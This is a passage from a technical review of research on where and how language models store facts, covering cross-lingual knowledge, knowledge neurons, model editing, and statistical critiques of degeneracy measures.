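| Shared | Similar | Subject and answer appear together |
| Transferred | Similar | Subject and answer do not appear together |

Zhao and colleagues use "language-independent" to mean that each language has its own representation of a fact. This is confusing because Chen and colleagues use the same term for neurons common to every language they tested.

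Zhao and colleagues found the active neurons by recording each neuron's value at the masked word, for facts that the model answered correctly, and comparing it with the neuron's average over other facts with the same relation. For example, if a neuron averages 0.5 over queries about where people worked but has a value of 2.0 on the query about William Pitt the Younger, the large difference counts as activity for that fact. This comparison removes much of what a neuron contributes to every query about workplaces, so the neurons it identifies are more specific to the fact than those included in a simple count of active neurons.

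For the query about Pitt, patterns of activity were similar for English and German, and for Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. The model may have had one representation of the fact for English and German and another for Indonesian and Malay. If so, a fact can have more than one representation without having a separate one for every language.

The researchers compared the 50 most active neurons for a fact in each language, dividing the number of neurons shared by two sets by the number of distinct neurons across both. The average over 30 languages was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50. English and Chinese scored 0.21, or about 17. This is much more overlap than chance would give, but more than half of the top neurons still differed. The overlap depended more on the fact than on how close the languages were geographically. Where English and Chinese had similar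 patterns, the reason was often a word written the same way in both, such as "Google".

Overlap is a matter of degree, so any boundary between independent and shared facts is partly arbitrary. The measure also shows which neurons are unusually active, not which ones the answer depends on. The same neurons can be active and still produce very different results. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model to translate from English into different Indian languages. In the middle and upper layers, the copies used almost the same neurons at almost the same rates, but their final-layer representations of the translated text had little in common. The study concerned translation, not facts, but it suggests that similar activity doesn't prove shared content.

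### Tracing facts to the training data

Whether a fact counts as shared or transferred depends on where the model could have learned it. Multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedia, so Zhao and colleagues searched each language's Wikipedia for short passages containing both the subject and the answer. If there were none but the model still answered correctly in that language, it might have learned the fact in another.

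Many of these cases had a simpler explanation. In "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega", the answer is part of the subject's name. A model could also guess from the name alone that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. After Zhao and colleagues set such cases aside, few facts remained in most languages, though some did in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. One hard-to-guess fact they give is that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. They conclude that transfer between languages occurs but is limited.

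Their search looked for exact matches, so it could have missed facts that were in the text, because Albanian and Slovenian change the endings of names according to their role in the sentence. It could also have counted facts that weren't there, because a subject and an answer can appear near each other without the text stating how they are related. The researchers applied the Wikipedia search to all the facts that the model answered correctly, whether or not their neurons overlapped between languages. A fact that was absent from the Albanian text may have come from another language, but the search can't show that the model used the same neurons for it in both.

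### Consistent answers and shared edits

A model that answers a question correctly in both English and Russian might have one copy of the fact or two. To find out which, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, changed facts in one language and checked whether the answers also changed in others. They tested models with 7 billion parameters on a dataset they built, CLIKE (Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing), which contains about 35,000 facts in 13 languages.

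They first measured consistency. If $K_1$ is the set of facts that a model knows in the first language and $K_2$ the set that it knows in the second, then

$$C_{1 \to 2} = \frac{|K_1 \cap K_2|}{|K_1|}$$

A fact that a model knew in a Cyrillic-script language had a 40% to 60% chance of being known in a Latin-script one, compared with only 10% to 20% in the other direction. Ifergan and colleagues suggest that models represent facts more robustly in Latin-script languages, but part of the difference comes from dividing the same number of shared facts by different totals. If a model knows 300 facts in English, 100 in Russian and 45 in both, it knows 45% of its Russian facts in English and 15% of its English facts in Russian.

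The researchers took 500 facts that a model knew in each language and edited the model to give a false answer in one language, such as a wrong birthplace for Bach in English. They measured sharing as the proportion of successful edits after which the model also gave the false answer in a second language. They made the edits with the rank-one method ROME, a related method that spreads each edit over several feed-forward layers, and ordinary training on the new answer. The three methods gave similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.87.

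In every model, the average fact was known in more languages than an edit to it reached. BLOOM had the most sharing between languages with different scripts, but its average sharing rate was only 8.4%, compared with a consistency of 36%. In most models, the same facts were often known in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, yet edits rarely carried over between those languages. Edits carried over most between languages with the same script, such as Russian and Bulgarian or French and Italian. Exceptions included a rate of 28% from Italian to Hindi in BLOOM.

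This is the most direct evidence here for separate copies, because it comes from changing a model's weights rather than only observing which neurons are active. But an edit can fail to carry over to another language even if the model stores only one copy. ROME writes the new answer for one key, and Bach's name in Hebrew letters may produce a different key even if both names lead to the same stored fact. The test also counts a fact as shared only if the new false answer appears in the second language, so it excludes edits that disrupt the old answer there without producing the new one.

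Consistency across languages can also be misleading. A model that guesses "Korean" from a Korean name will give the same answer in many languages without having stored the fact in any of them. Such guesses would raise consistency, but we could learn little from them about how many copies of a fact the model has.

The study also found that models could recall many facts in only some languages. On average, four models recalled 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical language. If a model could recall in its best language every fact it recalled in any language, its score in that language would rise by about half. (The paper's abstract puts the potential gain at 150%, which does not match these figures.) On the view that languages keep separate copies, the gap exists because many facts have no copy in most languages.

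### Experts that successful languages have in common

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) used such gaps to find where a model recalls a fact. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The two models studied have 128 experts in each of these layers and use eight per token.

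The researchers asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and grouped the languages by whether the model answered correctly. They looked for experts that the router used more in the languages with correct answers. To avoid experts with a general role, they left out the first and last few layers, subtracted each expert's average use in each language, and excluded experts that ranked among the most used for many questions. They selected at most 25 experts per question.

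To test the selection, they switched off the experts for a question and asked that question again in every language. As controls, they switched off the experts for a different question or the same number of randomly chosen experts.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of experts switched off | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost, the question's own experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
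| Correct answers lost, another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The comparison with another question's experts matters most because it shows that the selected experts were important for a particular question, not just for answering questions in general. For 18% of the questions in GLM-4.5-Air and 12% in Qwen3, the model could no longer answer correctly in any language. If each language had a completely separate copy of a fact, it would be surprising for one small set of experts to affect the answer in so many languages.

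Bandarkar and colleagues assumed that models mostly share knowledge between languages, and their method favours finding shared parts. It selects experts common to many of the languages in which the model answers correctly, so it would probably miss an expert that supported a fact only in Japanese. More than half of the correct answers survived when the researchers switched experts off. Some of those answers may have come from separate copies of a fact, but they may also have come from other routes to a shared copy. The researchers favour the shared copy explanation because switching experts off sometimes turned a wrong answer into a correct one, which suggests that the model can reroute.

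An expert also contains many neurons, because it is a small feed-forward network. Two languages could therefore use the same expert but different neurons within it. The researchers claim only that the selected experts are important for retrieving the fact, not that they store it.

### Missing copies and failures of access

A wrong answer in one language does not show that the model lacks the fact in that language. To answer a Spanish question about a British city, the model must interpret the question, retrieve the right city and produce its Spanish name. From the answer alone, we could not distinguish a failure at the first or last step from a missing copy of the fact.

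Zhao and colleagues found that multilingual BERT answered 16.94% of the queries correctly in Italian but only 1.34% in Japanese. For single-token answers, however, the scores were almost equal, at 15.27% and 15.34%. The Japanese figure rests on only 126 single-token answers, compared with 1,675 in Italian, and those may not be typical. Still, the model seems to have had trouble producing longer Japanese answers, which does not necessarily mean it lacked the knowledge.

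Other studies have looked for the stage at which recall goes wrong. According to von Rad and colleagues, *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may retrieve the correct answer in its middle layers but later fail to convert it into the language of the question. If so, the model's processing differs between languages mainly after it has retrieved the fact.

The *PolyFact* study gives two examples of this in OLMo 2. The researchers tracked how highly the model ranked the correct answer at each layer, in English and in the language of the question. For a question in Spanish, "London" ranked highly in the later layers but "Londres" did not. The model had found the right answer but failed to give its Spanish name. A Chinese question showed the same pattern. After the reinforcement learning described above, the name in the question's language overtook the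 English one in both cases. Two examples can't show how common this failure is, but they show that a wrong answer in Spanish need not be caused by a missing Spanish copy of the fact.

The training also improved accuracy in languages it did not include. On a separate test in which the model had to write its own answers, accuracy rose by 12.6 percentage points in Catalan, 11.5 in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese. The model is more likely to have become better at expressing what it already knew than to have learned Catalan copies of these facts from training that contained no Catalan. Some of the gain could also come from learning to give short answers in the right language.

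### Reaching a fact through another language

If a fact is present but hard to reach from one language, a model might find it by reasoning in another. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues tested this on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026). They told each model to translate the question into another language, reason in that language and answer in the original one. In some versions the other language was always English, while in others the model chose it after considering where the fact came from.

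They used part of CLIKE and a second dataset, ECLeKTic, whose facts concern subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of the 12 languages tested. The results on CLIKE were as follows:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.6% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 62.1% |
| 13 attempts in the question's language | 61.2% to 64.0%, depending on how they were combined |
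| Reasoning in English | 66.2% |
| Reasoning in a language the model chose | 70.4% |
| 13 attempts, with the model choosing the language each time | 75.0% |

Reasoning usually helps, so an improvement over direct answers does not by itself show that changing the language made a difference. The second and third rows are better controls. Reasoning in the question's language raised the score by 7.5 points, while reasoning in a chosen language raised it by 15.8 with about the same compute. Trying 13 times in the original language still scored lower than reasoning in a chosen language. On ECLeKTic, the gains were about 6 points with reasoning in the question's language and 15 with a chosen language.

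These results show that the models stored many facts that they failed to output when asked directly, but not that each fact had only one copy. If a model stored a fact only in a form tied to Japanese, an English question would fail and its Japanese translation would succeed. The same would happen if the model stored a single copy for all languages that was easier to reach from Japanese.

If facts were tied to the language in which the model learned them, telling the model to reason in that language should work best. On ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues found that the model answered 51.0% of questions correctly with this instruction, slightly less than the 53.1% when it considered the fact's origin and chose a language itself. The difference is small, and considering the origin may have helped in other ways, for example by bringing related facts into the context. But the results give no sign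 that the model can recall a fact only through its original language, or even that this language is always the best one to use.

Some facts may also be shared across languages more than others. Bandarkar and colleagues cite evidence that models mostly share knowledge between languages, with many exceptions, especially among less common facts. The capital of France appears in many training texts in every major language, which gives a model many chances to connect them, whereas the name of a regional bakery chain may appear in only one language.

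## The case that knowledge neurons do not store facts

When a model still recalls a fact after losing the fact's knowledge neurons, it may have a spare copy elsewhere, or the fact may never have been in those neurons. Sceptics prefer the second explanation. They accept that attribution finds neurons that influence an answer, but doubt that it finds where the model stores the fact. If they are right, redundancy is a sign that researchers have chosen the wrong unit, because single neurons don't correspond to facts.

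### Grammar in two neurons

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the method by applying it to grammar instead of facts. It uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other contains a single error, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Each pair has exactly one wrong answer, whereas a question about a fact, such as the capital of Canada, has many.

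From 1,000 of these pairs, Niu and colleagues extracted 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". They put each combination into 1,000 sentences and used Dai and colleagues' method to find the neurons in BERT that supported the correct word. The method identified one neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another, in the eleventh layer, for most combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with the plural words. Niu and colleagues set aside a third neuron that the method identified even more often for the singular words, because it also identified that neuron for 3% of the combinations with "these".

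Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely. It also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though these words were not used to find the neuron, and it made most singular words more likely. But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which occurs more often with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and only roughly matches a rule of grammar.

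They then compared how strongly the method localises grammar and facts. One of their measures captures how similar the attribution scores are from one prompt to the next. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, combined the $n$ lists into a matrix, and took the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The measure is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores ($\sigma_1^2 = n$) and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common ($\sigma_1^2 = 1$). In BERT, agreement between determiners and nouns scored between 0.55 and 0.67, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for factual relations. The neurons for grammar and for facts were also mostly in the same upper layers.

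Finding a small, consistent set of neurons for a fact is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there, because the same method finds sets for grammar that are just as small and consistent. This comparison does not rule out storage, since the upper layers of a model could hold both facts and grammatical patterns.

### Changed probabilities, unchanged answers

The intervention changed BERT's probabilities much more than its choices. BERT gave the correct determiner the higher probability in every pair before the intervention and in 94.8% of pairs afterwards. In three similar tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

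Niu and colleagues cite results on editing facts from Yao, Wang and colleagues' *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), which applied Dai and colleagues' editing method to two other models. The new answer replaced the old one in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Niu and colleagues argue that if the change in probability measures how much knowledge a neuron holds, these neurons can't hold much, because the rest of the model still determines the final answer.

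Proponents of degenerate neurons could reply that another set of neurons took over. Suppression alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the answer will usually survive. But the sceptics' explanation assumes less, because a prediction usually depends on many small contributions, as Geva and colleagues found, and can survive the loss of a few without a backup set.

### Edits that stop at the wording

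Niu and colleagues also tested the weaker claim, that a fact is stored in a band of layers, by editing models with ROME. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain".

They repeated these tests on a larger scale with GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They checked whether edits to 937 facts about capitals carried over to the reversed statements, and whether edits to 568 facts about people's fields of work carried over to the matching occupations. For example, a model edited to place Anaxagoras in linguistics instead of philosophy should also prefer to call him a linguist. The edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, but the scores on reversed statements and occupations were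 much lower.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", meaning associations between particular words. In their view, something should count as knowledge only if it still holds when a statement is replaced with an equivalent one.

The test of reversed statements is harsher than it looks. After the edit about Canada, the model passes only if it completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy". But nobody edited the capital of Italy, so the model now has two conflicting claims about Rome, and "Italy" isn't clearly wrong. The occupation test doesn't have this problem.

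The disagreement is also about definitions. Meng and colleagues had already found that the two directions of a statement need separate edits, and they still described their method, ROME, as editing facts. If a model learned "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, editing one would change something the model had stored, but not a single, abstract fact from which both sentences follow. Niu and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for that abstract fact, and their evidence that ROME doesn't change it is fairly strong.

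Niu and colleagues also question the causal tracing behind ROME, which suggested that feed-forward layers act before attention. When they traced subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention strongest around layer 25 and the feed-forward layers strongest at layers 30 to 35. For facts, they reproduced the original pattern on average but also found a weaker late effect from the feed-forward layers.

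### A set of neurons for each wording

Some of the criticism comes from the team that proposed degenerate neurons in 2023. All of them co-wrote *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether different wordings of the same fact lead to the same neurons. Dai and colleagues could not have noticed if the neurons differed, because their method kept only those that recurred in most of the paraphrases.

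The team located the neurons for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score. If $N_1, \dots, N_k$ are the sets for a fact's $k$ wordings, then

$$CS = \frac{\left|\{\text{neurons in at least two of the sets}\}\right|}{\left|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k\right|}$$

Suppose a fact has three wordings, with neurons 1, 2 and 3 for the first, 3, 4 and 5 for the second, and 6, 7 and 8 for the third. Only one of the eight neurons, neuron 3, appears for more than one wording, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. The team classified facts that scored above 0.1 as consistent, so this fact would qualify even though its third wording shares no neurons with the other two.

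The test covered 27,610 facts from ParaRel. The team used three versions of integrated gradients, including Dai and colleagues' version and its own, so that a flaw in one method would be less likely to determine the result.

| Model | Facts classified as inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of consistent facts, depending on the method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.20 to 0.21 |
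| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.16 to 0.19 |

Even the consistent facts had little consistency. On average, at least three-quarters of their neurons came up for only one wording.

Chen and colleagues use a significance test to support dividing facts into two kinds, but the test is circular because they sorted the facts by consistency score and then checked whether the two groups' scores differed. Low scores could also come from noise in the attribution, and three versions of the same method may share the same errors.

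Erasing facts gives better evidence. The team zeroed the weights of the neurons for one wording of a fact, then tested the model on that wording, on other wordings of the same fact and on unrelated facts. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts, first for GPT-2 and then for Llama 3. Presumably, the first two columns of scores give the share of facts that the model no longer got right, and the third gives the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

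| Neurons zeroed | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 6% / 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.65 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.50 | 202% / 105% |
| Those that score consistently across wordings | 0.55 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 10% / 9% |

In GPT-2, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact worked for that wording half the time but carried over to other wordings only 9% of the time. For consistent facts, the rates were 55% and 47%. The consistency score therefore predicts how well an erasure will carry over to other wordings. Erasing an inconsistent fact in most of its wordings required zeroing the neurons for all of them, which badly damaged the model's handling of ordinary text.

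The last row of the table comes from a new way of choosing neurons that, like MATRICE, favours those whose scores are high and consistent across the wordings. The improvement seems to be evidence against Chen and colleagues' view that a fact has no fixed set of neurons, although they present it as support. If each wording of these facts had its own neurons, a set chosen for consistency should not have erased the facts in 30% to 40% of the other wordings with so little damage elsewhere. Even inconsistent facts may have some shared neurons that a search on one wording at a time tends to miss.

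### Attention as the selector

The team's alternative, query localization, has two parts. The first is that neurons are tied to a query rather than a fact. Two ways of asking for the capital of China may each have their own neurons, and either set can produce "Beijing". The second is that attention selects among these sets, so the first wording activates its own neurons while those for the second remain mostly inactive.

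To test the second part, Chen and colleagues identified the positions in a query that received the most attention, then reduced or increased that attention. Reducing it lowered the activations of the query's own neurons and the probability of the answer, but had little effect on the neurons for other wordings or on randomly chosen neurons. Increasing it affected the answer much less. The team infers that attention was already selecting the right neurons and had little room to improve, and that it selects the fact rather than storing it.

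This result is weak evidence about what the neurons store. A neuron at the end of the query can respond to "China" only if attention has brought information about China to that position. Blocking that information would make the neuron less active whether it stored the fact or just promoted city names.

Query localization offers another way to interpret several neuron sets for one fact, which is that each set serves a different wording of the query. A model that loses one of these sets should then fail on the wording it served, whereas a model can lose one of several degenerate sets without harm.

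The erasure results fall between these predictions. With the neurons for a wording erased, GPT-2 apparently still answered that wording correctly in half of the cases and Llama 3 in about two-thirds, so some other part of the model must have supplied the answer. Query localization also can't fully explain the team's earlier findings. As Cao and colleagues pointed out, the 2023 method used only one query per fact in each language, so its interchangeable pairs came from within the neurons for a single wording. A model could have separate neurons for different wordings and spare capacity within each set.

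The team still describes neurons as storing knowledge, so it does not reach Niu and colleagues' conclusion. But the two positions are close, because a neuron that helps the model answer one wording of a question but not a paraphrase is easier to describe as part of a pattern of words than as the place where the model stores a fact.

### When zeroing neurons helps

If knowledge neurons store a fact, zeroing them should make the correct answer less likely. *Darkness Visible* reports the opposite for GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, it used Dai and colleagues' attribution method to select the top 20 neurons in the last of the model's 12 feed-forward layers, then set them to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose in 17 prompts, by between 0.3 and 24.3 percentage points, barely changed in two, and fell in one. The average change was a rise of 8.0 points.

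The paper's explanation is that these neurons control how the model adjusts a prediction it has already formed. Many of them push the output towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and". Given "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already favours "moon" before the last feed-forward layer. One group of neurons in that layer shifts the prediction towards "the", and the others together shift it back to "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Removing the first group leaves more of the original prediction intact.

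*Darkness Visible* therefore argues that integrated gradients measures a neuron's influence on the output, not whether the neuron stores the fact. It compares the neurons to highway signs, since changing a sign can redirect a lot of traffic even though the destination is elsewhere. Consistent with this, the method picked out the same few neurons for nearly all the prompts, whatever the fact. Four of them (numbers 1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) are also in Niu and colleagues' lists of grammar neurons for the same layer of the same model. Three of the four supported "himself", and the other supported singular verbs.

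Two further experiments tested more directly whether the layer stores facts. The first added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons that the paper had not assigned a role in controlling the output. The correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring words at some point for only 18 of the 160 prompts, and for none of the 15 capital cities. The second copied the activations of the selected neurons from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another. The capital did not transfer in any of the five attempts, though that is too few to establish much.

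The main result is puzzling because integrated gradients gives a neuron a positive score if it raises the probability of the answer. Zeroing the neurons with the highest positive scores should therefore lower that probability, unless the neurons interact strongly. *Darkness Visible* doesn't say whether it ranked neurons by their positive scores or by the absolute value of their scores. If it used absolute values, Dai and colleagues would never have selected many of the neurons it zeroed.

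The selection also differed in that Dai and colleagues searched all the layers and used paraphrases to filter out neurons with general roles. Their suppression experiment in BERT had the opposite result, and *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether its explanation applies to BERT. It also accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model can promote correct answers. Its suggestion that ROME changes the control of predictions instead of stored facts goes beyond its evidence, because ROME works best in the middle layers and the experiments concern the last one. The experiments do show that a neuron with a high attribution score can have a function unrelated to the fact.

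### Superposition

Superposition is a more general reason to doubt that neurons are the right unit. A model may need to represent more features, such as "this text is about Ireland", than it has neurons. It can do so by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Suppose 12 neurons contribute equally to a feature that produces the answer "Dublin", and the model needs only a third of their combined contribution to give that answer. An experimenter who divides them into three groups of four will find that any one group is enough. Each group will also affect other facts, because its neurons belong to other patterns. These results look like degeneracy, but the model has one pattern for "Dublin" rather than three copies of the fact.

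In this example, the experimenter created the groups, and any other division into fours would have worked just as well. Randomly regrouping the same neurons would test whether a fact has real components. If it does, the regrouping should destroy the effect, whereas under superposition it often won't matter. In the degeneracy papers, the team's clustering generally outperformed K-means and hierarchical clustering, which is some evidence that the boundaries between components are real, but the team did not compare it with random regrouping.

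Researchers who suspect superposition often use sparse autoencoders to look for the features directly. *Darkness Visible* predicts that this approach will be most useful for the roughly 3,040 neurons it could not interpret individually. Neither that paper nor the one by Niu and colleagues tested whether several neuron sets for a fact are parts of one feature, so superposition is a plausible explanation of redundancy that still needs direct evidence.

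### The defenders' replies

Those who study knowledge neurons have conceded part of the criticism. In the 2025 version of their degeneracy paper, Chen and colleagues write that the theory "proves valid under many conditions" but has limitations, and that analysing neurons remains valuable. They also write that critics, including Niu and colleagues, acknowledge that such analysis often leads to meaningful conclusions. This is a generous reading, because Niu and colleagues agree that people can interpret the patterns in these neurons but write that the neurons store no knowledge, either linguistic or factual.

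The 2025 paper also cites Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) as confirming that the attribution method is reliable. Sceptics could accept this without changing their position, because a method can reliably find the neurons that influence an answer even when the fact is stored elsewhere. They could also accept the team's experiments on learning new facts and coping with faulty queries, because neurons that only controlled the use of a fact could have produced both results.

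Chen and colleagues also defend the choice of neurons as the unit of study. They argue that neurons are the most natural unit and that claims about them are easier to check and apply than claims about features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives this some support by finding that small sets of neurons can carry out identifiable steps in recalling a capital. Convenience is a good reason to start with neurons, but it doesn't show that a model stores its facts in them.

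The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments with very selective effects. When Yona and colleagues reversed the Obama cell, they damaged recall about him but hardly affected recall about Donald Trump. A neuron that promoted "the" or plural nouns could not have done this. The Obama cell was in an early layer, at the position of the name, whereas Niu and colleagues' number neurons and those in *Darkness Visible* were in late layers, close to the output. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger for neurons that help produce the answer than for those that help identify the subject. However, even entity cells may only give access to facts rather than store them.

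## Does suppressing neurons reveal separate stores of a fact?

The evidence for interchangeable neuron sets is that a model keeps its answer while at least one of a fact's sets is active, and the answer's probability falls sharply when experimenters suppress all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that each set stores the fact. But a set of neurons can be enough to produce an answer without storing the fact. Suppose two neurons both respond to the name "Ireland", and a later layer turns either response into "Dublin". The model needs just one of the two neurons to answer, but the only copy of the fact is in the later layer.

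The pattern has at least four possible explanations. The sets could be separate stores, as Chen and colleagues believe. Their contributions to the answer could add up, while the softmax hides the loss of any one of them. Later layers could compensate for the suppressed neurons. Or the search could have selected sets that happen to show the pattern. More than one explanation can be true of the same fact.

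### Contributions that simply add up

Researchers call a word's score before the softmax its logit. If the correct answer has only one serious rival, its probability depends on its lead $d$, which is the difference between the two logits:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose "Dublin" leads "Cork" by 6, and two sets of neurons each contribute 4 to that lead. Neither set is a backup for the other, because each adds 4 whether or not the other is active. The table shows what happens when an experimenter suppresses them, and what would happen if the same sets supported an answer that started 2 behind its rival.

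| | Lead and probability, confident answer | Lead and probability, weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets active | 6, 0.998 | −2, 0.119 |
| One set suppressed | 2, 0.881 | −6, 0.002 |
| Both sets suppressed | −2, 0.119 | −10, 0.00005 |

For the answer with the large starting lead, suppressing one set of neurons lowers the probability by 12% and suppressing both lowers it by 88%, which looks like degeneracy. For the answer with the small lead, suppressing one set already lowers it by 98%. The neurons do exactly the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes only from the starting lead.

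The reason is that the same small loss of lead lowers a confident answer's probability by a smaller fraction. For an answer with probability $P$, that fraction is roughly $1-P$ times the loss. Losing 0.1 of lead lowers a probability of 0.95 by about 0.5% of its value and a probability of 0.30 by about 7%.

The 2023 definition of degenerate pairs doesn't rule this out. With a lower threshold of 0.15 and an upper threshold of 0.5, the confident answer's two sets would qualify, because suppressing one lowers the probability by 0.117 and suppressing both lowers it by 0.878. A wide gap between the thresholds excludes effects that add up in probability, but not effects that add up in logits. The sets would also pass the filter in the team's later method, which requires a probability of at least 0.3 with one set active.

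Measuring the damage in logits separates simple addition from backup. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the lead lost when an experimenter suppresses each set alone, and $L_{AB}$ the lead lost when both are off. The interaction between the sets is

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

In the example, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 for both answers. If either set could supply the full 8 alone, suppressing only one would not reduce the lead, and the interaction would be 8 − 0 − 0 = 8. When there are many rival words, the experimenter can use the log odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, instead of the lead.

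A published percentage fall in an answer's probability can't be converted into a change in log odds without the starting probability. Dai and colleagues found an average fall of 29%, which lowers the log odds by about 0.5 if the probability started at 0.40, but by about 2.2 if it started at 0.95.

Addition can also produce results that look like backup when there are more than two sets. If a lead of 7 comes from five sets that each contribute 1.4, suppressing one to five of them lowers the probability by 0.3%, 1.4%, 5.6%, 19.7% and 50.0%. The first four falls average 6.8%. Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern for Llama 2 facts with five components, with an average fall of 8.4% before the last component was suppressed and a fall of 49.9% after. This was one of their better results. They also describe the falls as staying below 20% while any component remains, which is true of the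 example too.

This example doesn't show that their sets are additive, because it assumes a very confident answer, and neither version of the paper reports the answers' probabilities before suppression or any results in logits. Even additive effects would not rule out separate stores, since two complete copies of a fact could each add 4 to the lead. The reported falls in probability don't distinguish two complete copies from two partial contributions.

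### What the curvature ratio rewards

Chen and colleagues' main measure of degeneracy, the generalized curvature ratio, makes the problem worse. Because it divides by the spread of the partial falls, it can rank two facts with three components each in the wrong order:

| Partial falls | Full fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 20% | 19 |
| 5% and 25% | 90% | 7.5 |

The first fact scores more than twice as high, although suppressing all its neurons leaves it with 80% of its original probability. The second loses nearly all of its probability but scores lower because its partial falls vary more. Because the ratio divides by the spread, it also stays the same when all the falls shrink by the same factor. If the first fact's falls were 0.10%, 0.11% and 0.20%, far too small to matter, it would still score 19.

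The numerator is an absolute value, so the ratio doesn't even require the full fall to be larger than the partial ones. Hierarchical clustering in Llama 2 seems to be a real case. For facts with three components, the average fall was 22.3% with some components suppressed and 6.5% with all of them suppressed, the reverse of degeneracy. The conference version still gives these facts an average ratio of 5.33. (The falls come from the preprint, but the two versions agree closely enough on facts with two components that they probably share the same measurements.)

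The additive example with five sets has a ratio of about 5.6. This is about twice the average of 2.76 that K-means gave for Llama 2 facts with five components, but well below the average of 12.49 from the team's own clustering. The higher average might reflect real backup in some facts. It might also come from a few facts whose partial falls were almost identical, because the ratio grows without limit as the spread of those falls approaches zero. A few such facts could raise the average much more than the median, which the team doesn't report.

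Under the simpler formula for facts with two components, the confident answer in the additive example would score 76. The new clustering averaged 45.1 for such facts in GPT-2.

The team also excluded any fact whose probability changed by more than 900% under suppression, because it judged that the model had not mastered that fact. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so this rule only removes facts whose answers became more than ten times as likely. Those answers probably did start with very low probabilities, as the team says, but it could have removed them by setting a minimum starting probability, without looking at the outcome. The rule also keeps rises of up to 900%, and a single rise of 800% cancels out sixteen falls of 50%, so the average falls could depend heavily on a few facts.

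### Sets that fit because the search chose them

A search that tests many combinations will find some that meet its criteria by chance. Thirty neurons form 435 pairs. If 1% of arbitrary pairs met the conditions for degeneracy and the pairs were independent, a search would find at least one such pair for almost 99% of facts. Finding degenerate pairs is therefore weak evidence unless we know how often other neurons would meet the same conditions.

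A model gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same query, so an accidental result here comes from the choice of query rather than from measurement noise. A pair can show the pattern for one wording but not another because of how the neurons happen to respond to the particular words. Testing the pair only on the query used to select it can't reveal this.

The pairs from the 2023 method barely affected GPT-2's answers when the team remeasured them. The preprint reports similarly weak results for Llama 2, with an average rise of 0.99% when one neuron was suppressed and an average fall of 1.99% when both were. Effects this weak can't show that a fact depends on having one of two interchangeable neurons, whatever thresholds the team used.

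The newer method's 0.3 filter selects for one half of the pattern. Passing it doesn't show that a cluster is sufficient for the answer, because the rest of the model may be sufficient on its own. In GPT-2, switching off all of an answer's components lowers its probability by 55.6% on average. If the filter switches off the same neurons, an answer that began at 0.70 would still be at 0.31 after an average fall, so a cluster that contributed nothing to it could pass.

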